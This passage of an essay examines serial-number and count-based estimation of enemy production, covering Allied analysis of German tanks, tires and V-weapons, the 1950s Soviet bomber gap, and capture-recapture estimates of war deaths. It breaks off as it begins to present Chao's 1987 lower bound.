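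Ruggles and Brodie put the sample at about 0.3% of the tires it represented. Their production figures suggest it was closer to 0.02%, since 175,000 tires a month for four and a half years comes to more than nine million. The discrepancy hardly matters for the estimates, because the precision of a serial-number estimate depends on how many units the analyst has seen, not on their share of the total.

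The first tire report came out in October 1943. After that, the Allies collected tire markings systematically, and by July 1944 they had more than 11,000, enough for monthly figures covering 98% of the industry. The analysts estimated production in early 1943 at 175,500 tires a month. The ministry's average for the whole of 1943 was 186,100, so the estimate was about 6% low. Other Allied agencies had estimated between 900,000 and 1,200,000 a month.

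### Tanks and the numbers nobody used

For tanks, the analysts began with about 1,200 chassis numbers. Most came from captured papers, such as log books, repair depot records and divisional lists of tanks, rather than from the tanks themselves. These numbers were not independent sightings, because one divisional list covered many tanks. Spare parts catalogs listed the range of chassis numbers for each model, which helped the analysts understand the numbering system.

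Each type of tank had a single series of serial numbers, shared among its makers, whereas each tire maker had its own series. All Mark I tanks had numbers below 20,000, for example, and all Mark IIs had numbers from 20,000 to 30,000. A central authority gave each maker one or more bands within a series, which the makers did not always use up. Two models of the same type never shared a block of 100 numbers, because round numbers made the parts catalogs easier to use. When a maker switched to a new model partway through a block, it left the rest of the block unused. Germany changed its tank designs constantly, so many numbers could go unused.

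To measure this, the analysts looked at where in each block of 100 their chassis numbers fell.

| Last two digits | Mark I | Mark II | Mark III | Mark IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 to 25 | 37% | 42% | 30% | 29% |
| 26 to 50 | 28% | 33% | 27% | 30% |
| 51 to 75 | 17% | 15% | 23% | 30% |
| 76 to 100 | 18% | 10% | 20% | 11% |

If makers had used every number, each quarter would hold about 25% of the sample. The low quarters hold more because makers filled each block from the bottom. Ruggles and Brodie say that calculating the share of numbers in use from this table was relatively simple, but they don't show how. One way is to assume that the fullest quarter had no unused numbers. For the Mark II, that quarter holds 42% of the sample, so four full quarters would hold 168 tanks for every 100 that existed, and about 60% of the numbers were in use. The same calculation gives 68% for the Mark I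 and 83% for the Mark III and Mark IV. An analyst who ignored the unused numbers would have overestimated Mark II production by about two-thirds.

The table also served as a rough check on the sample. In partly filled blocks, a higher quarter should never hold clearly more tanks than a lower one, and none did. This check would not have revealed that a sample lacked the newest tanks, but the analysts also had a separate estimate of production from engine serial numbers.

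The first tank report covered 1939 to 1942 and, like the tire report, put production far below what Allied intelligence had accepted. The accepted figure for all German tanks built up to then was about 40,000, while the analysts estimated no more than 14,000. For 1942 alone, the accepted figure was about 18,000 and the analysts' estimate was 3,400. *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* (2016), a web table compiled from books on German armor, lists 3,951 Mark IIs, IIIs, IVs and Tigers for that year. The analysts' estimate was about 14% below that count, and the accepted figure was more than four times that count.

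Field teams then began to examine captured tanks more closely, using forms with space for forty to fifty groups of markings. The unbroken series of gearbox numbers were especially useful because analysts had no gaps to correct for and only had to subtract replacement gearboxes.

Once the analysts knew how a series had developed, they could update an estimate from one or two new tanks, because a recent gearbox number showed how far the series had progressed. By January 1945, they knew how many Mark V tanks Germany had produced in November 1944.

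The chassis showed only the year of assembly, and late in the war some makers left out even that. But many components carried the month. If a tank captured in December 1944 had parts with dates from June to October, workers had probably assembled it in November.

For ammunition, the dates mattered more than the serial numbers. Prisoners and ground intelligence suggested that the German army was running short, which might have made ammunition plants worth bombing. Every round carried its exact date of assembly, and a short time between assembly and use would have indicated low stocks. The analysts found that this time was long for all but a few types, and the Allies decided not to target the ammunition industry. They later found that transport problems in particular areas had caused the shortages.

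### The Panther estimate

Shortly before D-Day, there were rumors that Germany was building large numbers of the Mark V (Panther) tank. British and American troops had encountered only one, and the Soviets had sent Britain another. The Soviet one probably dated from March 1943. Ruggles and Brodie say that the first came from Sicily and was assembled in February 1944, but the Allies had taken Sicily by August 1943, so at least one of those details must be wrong.

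The analysts looked at the rubber tires on the wheels inside the tracks. Each Panther had 48, by Ruggles and Brodie's count. Tire makers numbered their molds from 1, and each mold left its number on the tires it made. On the Soviet tank, all 48 tires came from one plant and had mold numbers from 1 to 9, each appearing three to eight times. The plant clearly had nine molds, because if it had been using a tenth equally often, there would have been less than a 1% chance that none of the 48 tires came from it.

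The other Panther had tires from three makers. The analysts had about 20 tires from one of these makers, with a highest mold number of 77. The average gap between the numbers was about 3, so they estimated that this maker had 80 molds. The formula m + m/k − 1 gives 79.85. Ruggles and Brodie never state the formula, but this is the one place where they describe the same reasoning.

Ruggles and Brodie give the margin of error in a footnote. Their estimate of 80 molds could be at most 4% too high, because there had to be at least 77 if the maker had skipped no numbers. They also put the odds at 13 in 14 that the estimate was less than 10% too low. If there had been 88 molds, the chance of 20 random tires all coming from the first 77 would have been (77/88)²⁰, or about 1 in 14. These odds assume that the tires were a random sample of the molds in use, which Ruggles and Brodie thought was probably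 true if the plant was running all its molds at full capacity.

The analysts used two methods to estimate tank production from the number of tire molds. They asked British manufacturers how many wheel tires a mold could produce, and subtracted an allowance for replacement tires. They also calculated the ratio of molds to tanks for the Mark III, IV and VI, whose production they already knew from serial numbers, and applied it to the Panther. The methods gave similar results, about 270 Panthers a month by February 1944. Ruggles and Brodie give the actual figure for that month as 276, while *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* lists 266 built and 256 accepted by the army.

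The estimate is close to all three, and it gave the Allies reason to expect far more Panthers in France than they had planned for. But the footnote's margin of error covers only the number of molds at one of three companies. Estimating tanks from molds required further guesses about how productive German molds were, how many wheels went to repairs and whether tank assembly kept up with the supply of wheels. Nobody calculated a margin of error for those guesses, so the estimate's error of only a few percent was probably partly luck.

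### What the codes concealed

After 1940, tank assemblers had to replace the names and trademarks on their nameplates with arbitrary three-letter codes for security. The analysts could still identify the makers because the codes changed only one of several identifying markings.

Most companies kept the style and lettering of their old nameplates, which were copper, plastic, steel or zinc. Krupp's plant at Magdeburg filed its name off the old plates and stamped "bqo" on them. Companies that did change their plates often kept the same bands of serial numbers. Army inspectors at each plant stamped every tank they accepted with a personal number, and these numbers also stayed the same. A few tanks had the company's full name written in their log books.

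With good files, analysts could trace a part to its maker from a single inspector's stamp. Before the first V-2 rocket hit England, an experimental one came down in Sweden, and the analysts studied more than 200 sets of markings on the wreckage. On the large nozzle they found the stamp of inspector 109. They knew from their files that he had also stamped certain heavy shells, whose maker had the code "aux". Other inspectors who had stamped "aux" ammunition had also stamped items marked "P*", made before the codes were introduced. Some of the "P*" items dated from 1938 and were special types that only Polte, in Magdeburg, made at the time. The Allies confirmed after the war that Polte had made the nozzle.

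The codes kept the analysts from identifying some of the gun makers and the company that assembled the V-2. A maker's name would have helped the Allies decide where to bomb, but concealing it did little to hide how much the maker had produced. To hide output, Germany would have had to scramble the serial numbers, and Ruggles and Brodie don't describe any attempt to do so.

The strategic reporting in this case seems to have affected the rival estimates more than those based on serial numbers, because propaganda could influence what an analyst found reasonable but did not change the numbers on gearboxes. Ruggles and Brodie blame the inflated tank figures on a myth of German invincibility that Nazi propagandists had built on the victories in Poland and France.

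### The estimates against German records

| Product and period | Serial-number estimate | German records | Error | Other Allied estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks per month, June 1940 | 169 | 122 | +39% | 1,000 |
| Tanks per month, June 1941 | 244 | 271 | −10% | 1,550 |
| Tanks per month, August 1942 | 327 | 342 | −4% | 1,550 |
| Tires per month, early 1943 | 175,500 | 186,100 | −6% | 900,000 to 1,200,000 |
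| Trucks, 1942 | 97,300 | 79,827 | +22% | about 200,000 |
| Half-tracks, 1941 to 1944 | 48,900 | about 52,700 | −7% | none given |
| 7.5 cm Pak 40 guns, 1942 | 2,200 | 2,112 | +4% | none given |

The largest error in the serial-number estimates of tank production, for June 1940, was 47 tanks a month, compared with 878 for the rival estimate. The rival tank figures come from an August 1942 document combining the views of American and British intelligence. The comparison slightly favors the serial-number analysts, who started later and could use papers captured in the meantime. But the accepted figures were still far too high when their first tank report came out.

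It is also unclear whether the tank figures are averages or counts for single months. Ruggles and Brodie describe them as monthly averages for 1940 to 1942, but each row is labeled with a single month. For August 1942, the counts for each tank type in *German Tank Monthly Acceptances* add up to 323, which would make the estimate of 327 slightly too high instead of slightly too low.

Trucks are the only product in the table that the analysts clearly overestimated, with an error of about 55% for heavy trucks. Ruggles and Brodie suspect that the ministry counted only trucks for direct military use. They could not confirm this, but the records they had from a number of individual plants support it, since almost none of the estimates for those plants exceeded actual production.

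They also checked whether the analysts had identified the most important makers. For Panther production in 1944, the estimated shares of the three main assemblers were 40%, 29% and 28%, and the actual shares were 35%, 31% and 31%. For choosing bombing targets, ranking the plants correctly mattered more than getting the exact total.

### "246 against 245"

Popular accounts of the German tank problem often say that statisticians estimated production at 246 tanks a month, conventional intelligence estimated 1,400, and the true figure was 245. Mental Floss' *How the Allies Used Germany's Serial Numbers Against Them* gives the 1,400 as the estimated monthly rate from June 1940 to September 1942.

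Neither 246 nor 245 appears in Ruggles and Brodie's article. The numbers almost certainly come from averaging the three tank rows above. The estimates of 169, 244 and 327 average 246.7, which someone must have truncated to 246. The recorded figures of 122, 271 and 342 average 245. The rival figures average 1,367, or about 1,400.

The averages are arithmetically correct, but they make the method look far more accurate than it was because the three errors (+47, −27 and −15) nearly cancel out. Ignoring their signs, the average error was about 30 tanks a month, or 12% of production. Three months also can't represent a period of more than two years in which production nearly tripled. Ruggles and Brodie warn that errors tend to balance out in totals over long periods, so they plotted separate yearly estimates by type when they assessed the overall accuracy.

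Popular accounts can also misdescribe how the analysts worked. Scientific American reprints the tank table and says the Allies "used precisely this method", meaning they added the average gap to the largest serial number. Ruggles and Brodie describe that reasoning for wheel molds, but for tanks they describe working out the bands, correcting for empty places in the blocks and checking the result against engines and gearboxes. If the analysts had applied the formula directly to the Mark II chassis numbers, they would have overestimated production by at least 20,000 tanks, because the series started at 20,000.

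### Flying bombs, test rockets and assault guns

The worst overestimate was for the V-1, the pilotless flying bomb that Germany began launching at London in June 1944. Field teams recorded more than 100 kinds of markings from the wreckage. The analysts could not decipher the complicated numbering of the finished bombs from their sample, so they counted components such as air grids and fuel controls.

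This worked at first. They estimated that Germany had built 13,000 bombs before the first launch, and documents and interviews later suggested about 12,000. But they estimated that it had built another 18,000 in June and July 1944, when the true figure was probably no more than 6,000. The estimate was too high because the component factories had kept producing after Germany ran short of the sheet metal it needed for final assembly.

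The component counts seem to have been accurate. Every flying bomb needs a fuel control, so the number of fuel controls sets an upper bound on the number of bombs. The mistake was to treat that bound as an estimate, which works only if assembly keeps pace with parts production. The Panther estimate relied on the same assumption about wheels and tanks, and in that case the assumption happened to be about right.

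The analysts had some warning of the error, because their figures for different V-1 components did not match the rate at which Germany was launching the bombs, but they could not explain the difference during the war. The figures agreed with each other, but this did not show that they matched the number of finished bombs, because production of all the components was running ahead of assembly for the same reason. Ruggles and Brodie think that the component factories would eventually have cut back, which would have exposed the error, but V-1 production ended only about three months after the bottleneck began.

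The V-2 was easier to analyze because its serial numbers formed a simple continuous series and the finished rocket's serial number appeared on several components. The first study used only seven rockets, and the most complete study used 25.

| Period | Estimate | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to September 15, 1944 | 670 (minimum) | 1,900 | −65% |
| September 15 to October 29 | 1,030 | 900 | +14% |
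| October 29 to November 24 | 700 | 600 | +17% |
| November 24 to mid-January 1945 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 0 |
| Mid-January to February 15 | 700 | 700 | 0 |

The first estimate missed 1,230 rockets. Germany had used many early rockets in tests and numbered them in a separate series. The analysts' sample came from rockets that fell on England and Belgium, so it had practically no chance of including the test rockets. However, the report had called its figure of 670 a minimum, which was correct.

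The later rows are impressive for such small samples, but the two zero errors are weak evidence of the method's precision. With 25 rockets from a series of about 4,000, the formula has a standard deviation of about 160, nearly a quarter of a typical month's output. Dates on the components would have helped, but exact agreement still takes some luck and some rounding, since all the actual figures are in whole hundreds.

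The analysts underestimated production of assault guns, which were turretless vehicles on a tank chassis, more than that of any other armored vehicle. Their estimates were 18% too low for 1940 and 1941, 71% too low for 1942 and 62% too low for 1943. The field teams had neglected assault guns in favor of tanks (one collector had a reputation for being "Panther-happy"), so the analysts had no markings at all for many types. The collectors' habits gave these types no chance of entering the sample, even though Germany made no effort to hide them.

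*German Tank Monthly Acceptances* lists about 790 assault guns for 1942 and 3,250 for 1943. If those totals are right, the analysts missed about 560 assault guns in the first year and 2,000 in the second. From 1942 to 1943, production of the Mark III tank fell from 2,605 to 235, while most of the new assault guns used the same chassis. An observer who counted only tanks would have thought the production line had closed, when it had switched to assault guns. By 1943, assault guns made up more than a third of the combined output of tanks and assault guns in that table.

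The analysts knew that the assault gun figures were doubtful. They also estimated how many guns were made for these vehicles, and that number implied the true, much higher level of vehicle production. They did not adopt the higher figure, and the field teams continued to give priority to tanks.

### Who did the grading

Ruggles and Brodie had taken part in the work they were assessing, and they chose which comparisons to print. Their main evidence for overall accuracy is a chart that compares individual estimates, by type and year, with the ministry's figures. They say that more than 90% of the estimates had errors too small to impair the analysis, and that all the large errors were underestimates.

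The chart covers seven kinds of equipment but not the V-1. With 18,000 bombs estimated and 6,000 or fewer built, the V-1 would have been a conspicuous exception to the second claim. Leaving it out is fair because the ministry's V-1 figures conflicted with reports from the assembly plants, so there was no reliable total to plot. The paper discusses the V-1 error openly a few pages later, but a reader who looks only at the chart will get too favorable an impression of the estimates.

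The estimates tended to be too low, which fits the lopsided errors of the serial-number formula. A series the analysts never saw added nothing to their total, as happened with the test rockets. The V-1 estimate could be far too high because the analysts were counting parts instead of finished bombs.

Possible help from codebreaking is another reason to be careful about crediting the method with all of this accuracy. *Economic Intelligence*, a post on the Stratigery blog, notes that the Allies' breaking of the German Enigma cipher remained secret until 1974, so an article published in 1947 could not have mentioned it. It raises the possibility that the analysts might have been checking figures from decoded messages, or providing cover for them. It offers no evidence for either, and the analysts' mistakes suggest that any such help was limited. An analyst who had seen decoded production figures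 for the V-1 would hardly have reported three times the true number, and the agencies that kept estimating 1,550 tanks a month don't seem to have had such figures for tanks either.

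## Soviet bombers in the 1950s

In the mid-1950s, American intelligence agencies came to believe the Soviet Union was building long-range bombers faster than the United States. Newspapers and politicians called the supposed lead the "bomber gap", but it turned out not to exist. Much of the early evidence came from air displays in Moscow. Unlike the German manufacturers, who had numbered their tanks for their own convenience, the Soviet officials who planned the displays knew foreign governments would be counting the aircraft.

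The Americans had little other evidence. According to a 1992 CIA history of the U-2 spy plane, a CIA official told a meeting of Air Force advisers in August 1953 that the best intelligence available on the Soviet interior was German air force photography from the Second World War, which did not reach beyond the Urals.

### What observers counted in Moscow

The Myasishchev M-4 caused the alarm. It was a four-engine jet bomber that NATO called the Bison and that appears in early American documents as the Type 37. It looked like a Soviet equivalent of the B-52, which was only then going into production. An American attaché spotted one at Ramenskoye airfield, south of Moscow, in 1953, and another flew in the May Day parade of 1954.

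In April 1955, observers at rehearsals for the next parade saw as many as ten Bisons in the air at once. The National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council dated April 27, reports this count and the Air Force's interpretation of it. More Bisons flew at the Aviation Day display in July, along with three of the new Bear turboprop heavy bombers.

The CIA brief *Soviet Aviation Show Off Plans* (June 1955) describes a "surprising new policy" of seeking publicity for Soviet aircraft. Soviet engineers at a trade fair in Toronto had called an American air display obsolete and suggested that the world look out for "something new" on Aviation Day.

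### From ten aircraft to 247

The Air Force reasoned that if ten Bisons could fly together, at least 17 must exist. In effect, it assumed each Bison had a 59% chance of being in the air and divided ten by 0.59. The briefing gives no reason for this ratio, but analysts normally allowed for aircraft under repair.

To have 17 Bisons by April 1955, the factory must have started series production by about August 1954, a year earlier than analysts had thought, and built roughly two aircraft a month. The Air Force assumed that output would accelerate to a peak of 13 a month. It expected 55 Bisons by the end of 1955, which required almost five a month for the rest of the year, and 247 by the end of 1957, which required an average of eight a month for two more years.

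The briefing gives no factory floor space, workforce or learning rate to support this growth. The CIA's later *Quarterly Estimate of the Production of Aircraft in the Sino-Soviet Bloc* (1956) shows how analysts could fill such a gap. It projected output along a "production acceleration curve", using a method drawn from the postwar experience of American aircraft companies. Factories do speed up as their workers gain practice, but such a curve describes a plant whose owner wants more aircraft and has solved the early problems, and neither condition was certain for the Bison.

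The growth assumption probably contributed more to the forecast's error than the count did. Even if the ten aircraft in the rehearsal were the only ones that existed, scaling the forecast down by 10/17 would still give 145 Bisons by the end of 1957. Two years after the rehearsal, the CIA estimated that Soviet units had only 35 to 45.

Before the rehearsals, analysts expected about 50 jet heavy bombers in service by mid-1957. This forecast was nearly correct, though partly by luck, because they had the start of production wrong. Seeing ten real aircraft led the Air Force to replace it with a forecast that was several times too high.

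### Whether the same aircraft flew past twice

The best-known story about the bomber gap is about the July display. According to *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a CIA history of American efforts to understand Soviet strategy, the same ten Bisons appear to have circled the reviewing stand in different formations. Observers thought they had seen at least 20, and after allowing for grounded aircraft they could assume a fleet of up to 40.

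The evidence for a repeat pass is rather thin. The CIA history hedges its account and names no pilot, Soviet order or attaché's report. Citing Lawrence Freedman's *US Intelligence and the Soviet Strategic Threat*, it adds that the ten were probably every Bison built so far. Other accounts differ. Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes ten Bears and Bisons passing six times, while Weapons and Warfare reports that about thirty bombers appeared to take part. A repeat pass would have been easy to arrange and would fit the publicity campaign, but none of this proves that it happened or that the organizers meant to inflate the count.

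The story also cannot explain the first jump in the estimates, because the Air Force had its figure of 247 by late April, more than two months before the July display. It based that figure on ten aircraft that observers saw simultaneously, so the fleet had at least ten aircraft, whatever the organizers intended. The sum of successive formations is not a reliable lower bound unless observers can tell the aircraft apart, since the same aircraft could fly past more than once.

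### How a display misleads

The 59% might have been a reasonable guess for an ordinary day at a base. For a parade, the Soviet air force could repair every aircraft, cancel other flights and fly all the aircraft it had. If it did so in April 1955, each Bison had a 100% chance of being included, and the right estimate was ten. A display raises the chance of seeing the units that the owner wants seen, so an observer who keeps using the everyday probability will overestimate the total.

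An analyst cannot tell from the count alone that this has happened. If the Soviet Union had owned 34 Bisons and hidden 24, observers would still have seen ten, and the Air Force's estimate of 17 would have been half the true number. To tell whether an estimate is too high or too low, the analyst needs evidence about the owner's motives or a second way of counting.

The May Day display of 1957 suggests that the number of bombers flown depended little on the size of the fleet. The CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957) lists 10 Bisons and 9 Bears over Red Square. Applying the 1955 ratio again would have given an estimate of 17, less than half the number the CIA thought was in service. The method may have overestimated the fleet in 1955, but it would have underestimated it in 1957.

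In May 1957, American agencies checked five estimates, including one of Soviet heavy bomber strength, for possible hoaxes. Their joint study, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), lists releasing correct information selectively while holding back essential parts as one method of deception. It also explains that Moscow could gain from appearing stronger than it was, because the United States might strain its economy to catch up or become so cautious that it gave way in a dispute it could have won.

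A boast can provoke a buildup that the boaster wants to prevent, and the bomber gap increased the pressure for more B-52s. According to the study, successful deception often depends on learning how the victim has reacted. It is unclear whether Soviet leaders foresaw or wanted the American reaction.

### The forecasts and the fleet

The CIA's *Soviet Gross Capabilities for Attack on the US and Key Overseas Installations* (March 1956) is a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the American intelligence agencies. It describes its evidence as "incomplete and sometimes even fragmentary". The agencies therefore relied partly on their judgment of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. They reasoned that missiles would not be ready to replace bombers by 1959, so the Soviet Union would put substantial effort into building bombers. They also warned that it might concentrate on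 missiles instead, which it did.

The table compares the main forecasts with later figures. The forecasts from 1956 come from the CIA's May 1957 memorandum *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength*. Those from the next two years come from *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, in which the president's son and aide listed the old and new forecasts side by side.

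| Forecast made in | Forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | about 100 jet heavy bombers by mid-1959 | fewer than 100 Bisons ever built, or about 150 |
| April 1955 (Air Force) | 247 Bisons built by the end of 1957 | fewer than 100 Bisons ever built, or about 150 |
| 1956 | about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears in units by mid-1957 | 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in May 1957 |
| 1956 | about 800 heavy bombers in units by mid-1960 | never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
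| 1957 | 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960 | never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |
| 1958 | 100 to 200 heavy bombers and tankers in 1960 | never more than 150, plus 50 tankers |

The figure of 150 bombers and 50 tankers comes from *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, by the intelligence historian Raymond Garthoff. Bison production is less certain than German tank production, which analysts could check against a ministry's records. The CIA history puts the number built at fewer than 100 but gives no source, while CIA briefing notes (1965) give an estimated total of 150. The forecast of 800 heavy bombers was at least four times any of these figures.

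Garthoff notes that the agencies underestimated the Soviet medium bomber force from 1954 to 1957 but greatly overestimated the number of tankers that could have refueled it in flight. They expected 850 tankers by 1959, but the Soviet Union acquired about 70. Soviet factories were building many medium bombers, which could reach Europe and Asia but could reach the United States only on one-way missions.

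### What corrected the estimate

The correction began before the U-2 flew over the Soviet Union. In a quarterly estimate giving its judgment as of June 25, 1956, the CIA put Bison production through 1955 at no more than 27, about half of the 55 that the Air Force had forecast. Observers had seldom seen Bisons at the Moscow factory that built them, which the CIA considered strong support for the lower number.

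They still relied on the acceleration curve for 1956. Their table shows 13 Bisons in the first quarter and 16 in the second, for a cumulative total of 56. A late footnote says that the factory had possibly built fewer than ten in those six months, and that the total was probably no more than about 35. The projection for the half-year was therefore about three times too high, even though it started from a much better count. (The document is dated July 20, so the late evidence could have come from the first U-2 photographs, but the footnote does not identify it.)

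Censors removed the passage just before the figure of 27. It may have described tail or serial numbers, which would have followed naturally from the wartime work on tanks, but the released text does not confirm this.

The first U-2 mission over the Soviet Union, on July 4, was intended partly to count Bisons at major airfields. The Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)* reports that the early flights photographed nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviet Union had almost 100, according to *Metz, France*, a museum web page on the flights.

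Air forces keep bombers together, which weakens the evidence from nine empty bases. If 100 Bisons were stationed at five of 30 bases, and nine of the 30 were photographed at random, there would be a 14% chance that the photographs showed none of the aircraft. If each aircraft instead had an independent 30% chance of appearing, the chance of seeing none would be practically zero. The Cold War Museum also cautions that the empty bases did not by themselves settle what the Soviet Union was producing.

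Bisons could be counted more reliably at the factory than at parades. Organizers could choose which bombers flew over Red Square, but it was much harder to get a bomber into service without sending it through its only factory and test airfield. All Bisons came from Plant 23 in Moscow, and because its runway was short, they went on to Ramenskoye for final checks before delivery. The second U-2 flight, on July 5, photographed Ramenskoye. Garthoff credits the CIA's detailed analysis of production facilities, using U-2 photographs and other technical intelligence, with deflating the bomber gap by 1958.

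The official forecasts were slow to change. In the memorandum of May 1957, the CIA's estimators acknowledged that Soviet production had again fallen behind their projections and that the forecast of 800 was in doubt. They noted that their figures for bombers in service came from observed deliveries and should be treated as minimums. But they did not want to revise the bomber forecast separately from the other military forecasts, and they hoped for better evidence within months. The estimate later that year still predicted 400 to 600 heavy bombers and tankers for 1960.

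### What the estimators stood to gain

In American intelligence, each military service took the lead in estimating its Soviet counterpart. The Air Force therefore supplied the figures on Soviet bombers while also asking for more bombers of its own. In April 1956, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Stuart Symington, who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, opened hearings on whether American air power was adequate. Around the same time, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson raised the B-52 production goal from 17 a month to 20. The following year he cut the goal to 15 and said that intelligence had overestimated Soviet production, as Time's *Defense Airplane Slowdown* reported.

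According to Garthoff, the CIA at first accepted the Air Force's projections. It later had its own reasons to favor a lower figure, because the U-2 was a CIA program and a correct estimate based on its photographs would strengthen the agency's claim to a larger role in military analysis. In November 1956, the CIA began giving Congress lower figures for Bison production without revealing their source. Some members of Congress, who did not know about the U-2 and so could not judge the evidence, suspected the motives behind both the old figures and the new ones.

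The services also disagreed about the 1957 forecast of 400 to 600 bombers and tankers. The Air Force held that the figures covered only bombers and that any tankers would be additional. The Army and the Joint Staff thought the figures were too high, and the Navy favored the lower end. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so each position matched a budgetary interest. A position that suited a service's budget could still be correct, but even the Navy's 400 was at least twice the actual force. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the argument continued into 1959, when most agencies thought Bison production had fallen to about one a month and the Air Force thought it was two.

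According to Garthoff, all the agencies also believed that underestimating the Soviet threat could lead to defeat, while overestimating it would only lead to more defense than necessary. This belief would have pushed estimates upward even without the desire for bigger budgets or the sight of Bisons flying in a parade. Martin Verrier, in *Overestimating Soviet Airpower*, compares American assessments of Soviet jet fighters from 1945 to 1953 with Soviet and Russian sources, and finds that the Americans were already overestimating Soviet air power in those years.

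## War deaths in Peru and Gaza, estimated from overlapping lists

When two organizations record the names of people killed in a war, an analyst can usually tell which names appear on both lists, whereas observers at the Moscow air displays could not be sure whether the same bomber had flown past twice. The number of names on both lists helps the analyst estimate how many deaths neither organization recorded. This method is called capture-recapture because biologists used it to count fish. They caught some of the fish in a lake, marked and released them, and then counted how many fish in a later catch had marks.

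### Two lists and the names they share

Suppose one list has a names, another has b names, and c names appear on both. If the lists are independent, the calculation is the same as for the two observers who each listed some of the small factories:

estimated total = ab/c

Suppose one list has 400 names, another has 300, and 120 names appear on both. The first list includes 40% of the second, and if it also includes 40% of all deaths, the total is 400 / 0.4 = 1,000. Together the lists contain 580 different names, which would leave 420 deaths on neither list.

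Neither list has to be nearly complete. If the longer list lost a random half of its names, it would have 200, of which about 60 would match the other list, and the estimate would still be 1,000. The method also works if only one of the lists is equally likely to include every death, however selective the other is.

Chance causes only a modest error here. The variance is roughly ab(a − c)(b − c)/c³, which gives a standard deviation of 59 deaths. Errors in matching the lists can matter more. They occur because names have variant spellings and relatives may misremember ages. An analyst who failed to recognize 12 of the 120 shared names would estimate 1,111 deaths instead of 1,000.

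### Lists that miss the same people

Suppose 1,000 people died, half in easy-to-reach places, where each of two lists includes 60% of the dead, and half in hard-to-reach places, where each includes 10%. Within each half, the lists are independent. Each list then has 300 + 50 = 350 names, and they share 180 + 5 = 185. The estimate is 350 × 350 / 185 = 662, about a third too low.

Most names on each list come from the accessible half, which the other list also covers well, so the overlap makes both lists look more complete than they are. The usual 95% interval would run from about 617 to 707, far below the true total of 1,000. If the analyst knows which half each death belongs to, estimating the halves separately solves the problem, since 300 × 300 / 180 and 50 × 50 / 5 both equal 500.

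Lists that mostly cover different areas cause the opposite error. Suppose the deaths are split evenly between the towns and the countryside, and each organization works mainly in one of them, recording 60% of the deaths there and 10% of those in the other. Each list has 350 names, as before, but only 60 names are on both. This small overlap makes the formula overestimate the number of unrecorded deaths.

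| Coverage of 1,000 deaths | Names on each list | Names shared | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each list includes 35% everywhere | 350 | about 122 | 1,000 |
| Both include 60% of one half and 10% of the other | 350 | 185 | 662 |
| The same, but each list favors a different half | 350 | 60 | 2,042 |

Researchers who study wars usually worry more about estimates that are too low, because a death with no surviving witnesses or in a remote village is hard for any organization to record. Estimates can also be too high, because an organization may avoid repeating work that another has done, and relatives who have reported a death once may not report it again.

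### What a third list adds

With three lists, a recorded death can appear in seven combinations, such as on all three or on only the first. The analyst wants to estimate the eighth group, the deaths on none of the lists. The extra information from a third list lets the analyst drop the assumption that any two lists are independent.

The most common way to do this is a log-linear model. It expresses the logarithm of the expected number of deaths in each combination as a sum of terms, one for each list and one for each pair of lists that may depend on each other. To get an estimate, the analyst has to leave out the term for all three lists together. This amounts to assuming that the dependence between any two lists, measured as an odds ratio, is the same among deaths on the third list as among deaths not on it. The number of unrecorded deaths is then

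(on all three × only A × only B × only C) / (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C)

Adding a third list with the same 60% and 10% coverage raises the estimate from 662 to 771, which is still 23% too low. The error remains because the dependence between two of the lists differs slightly between deaths that are on the third list and deaths that are not.

Latent class models instead assume that the dead fall into a few hidden groups and that the lists are independent within each group. A model with two groups would suit this example exactly, but it would need at least four lists. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) shows that the data can determine the total in such a model only if there are at least twice as many lists as groups. Researchers have nevertheless fitted models with more groups than this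 rule allows.

### Why the data cannot settle the question

Adding lists never removes the need for an assumption about the deaths on none of them, and that assumption cannot be tested against the data. The proof uses the lists of 400 and 300 names, which give three counts: 280 deaths on only the first list, 180 on only the second and 120 on both. For any total of 580 or more, a model can give each of these three combinations a probability equal to its count divided by the total, and give the remaining probability to being on neither list. The model predicts exactly the observed counts, whichever total is chosen.

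If there were 2,000 deaths, for example, these probabilities would be 14%, 9% and 6%, leaving 71% for deaths on neither list. This fits the counts just as well as a total of 1,000 does. With 1,000 deaths the lists are independent, while with 2,000 a death on the first list has a 30% chance of being on the second, compared with 15% for deaths in general. Choosing between the two totals requires knowing how the lists came about. The same argument applies to any number of lists, because deaths that appear on none of them can't be counted.

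An analyst can still test parts of a model. For example, the observed counts may show that a log-linear model should have included the term for a particular pair of lists. But a good fit to the observed counts is not evidence that the model correctly estimates the number of deaths missing from every list. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues conclude that researchers who cannot justify an assumption about that number should not publish an estimate.

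Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues demonstrate the problem with data from Kosovo. Three organizations had interviewed refugees, and investigators for the war crimes tribunal had reported on exhumations. Their four lists name 4,400 civilians killed between March and June 1999. Aleshin-Guendel and colleagues think the lists of the American Bar Association and Human Rights Watch are plausibly independent, because the two organizations interviewed in similar places and did not try to include or exclude each other's witnesses. Those lists have 1,528 and 685 names, with 108 in common, which gives an estimate of 9,691 deaths. The standard log-linear assumption, applied to all four lists, gives 16,941. That assumption concerns ratios of odds ratios, and it is hard to say what would make it true or false of interviews with refugees.

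The Kosovo Memory Book, a later name-by-name record, provides a partial check on these numbers. It lists 13,517 people killed or missing in connection with the whole war. If it is close to complete, the estimate of 16,941 civilians killed in three months cannot be right. The lower estimate could still be wrong, and moderate dependence between the two lists would raise it to nearly 13,000.

### Chao's lower bound

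The statistician Anne Chao showed in 1987 that a weaker assumption is enough for a lower bound. Let t be the number of lists, n the number of different names on them, f₁ the number of names that appear exactly once and f₂ the number that appear exactly twice. Then

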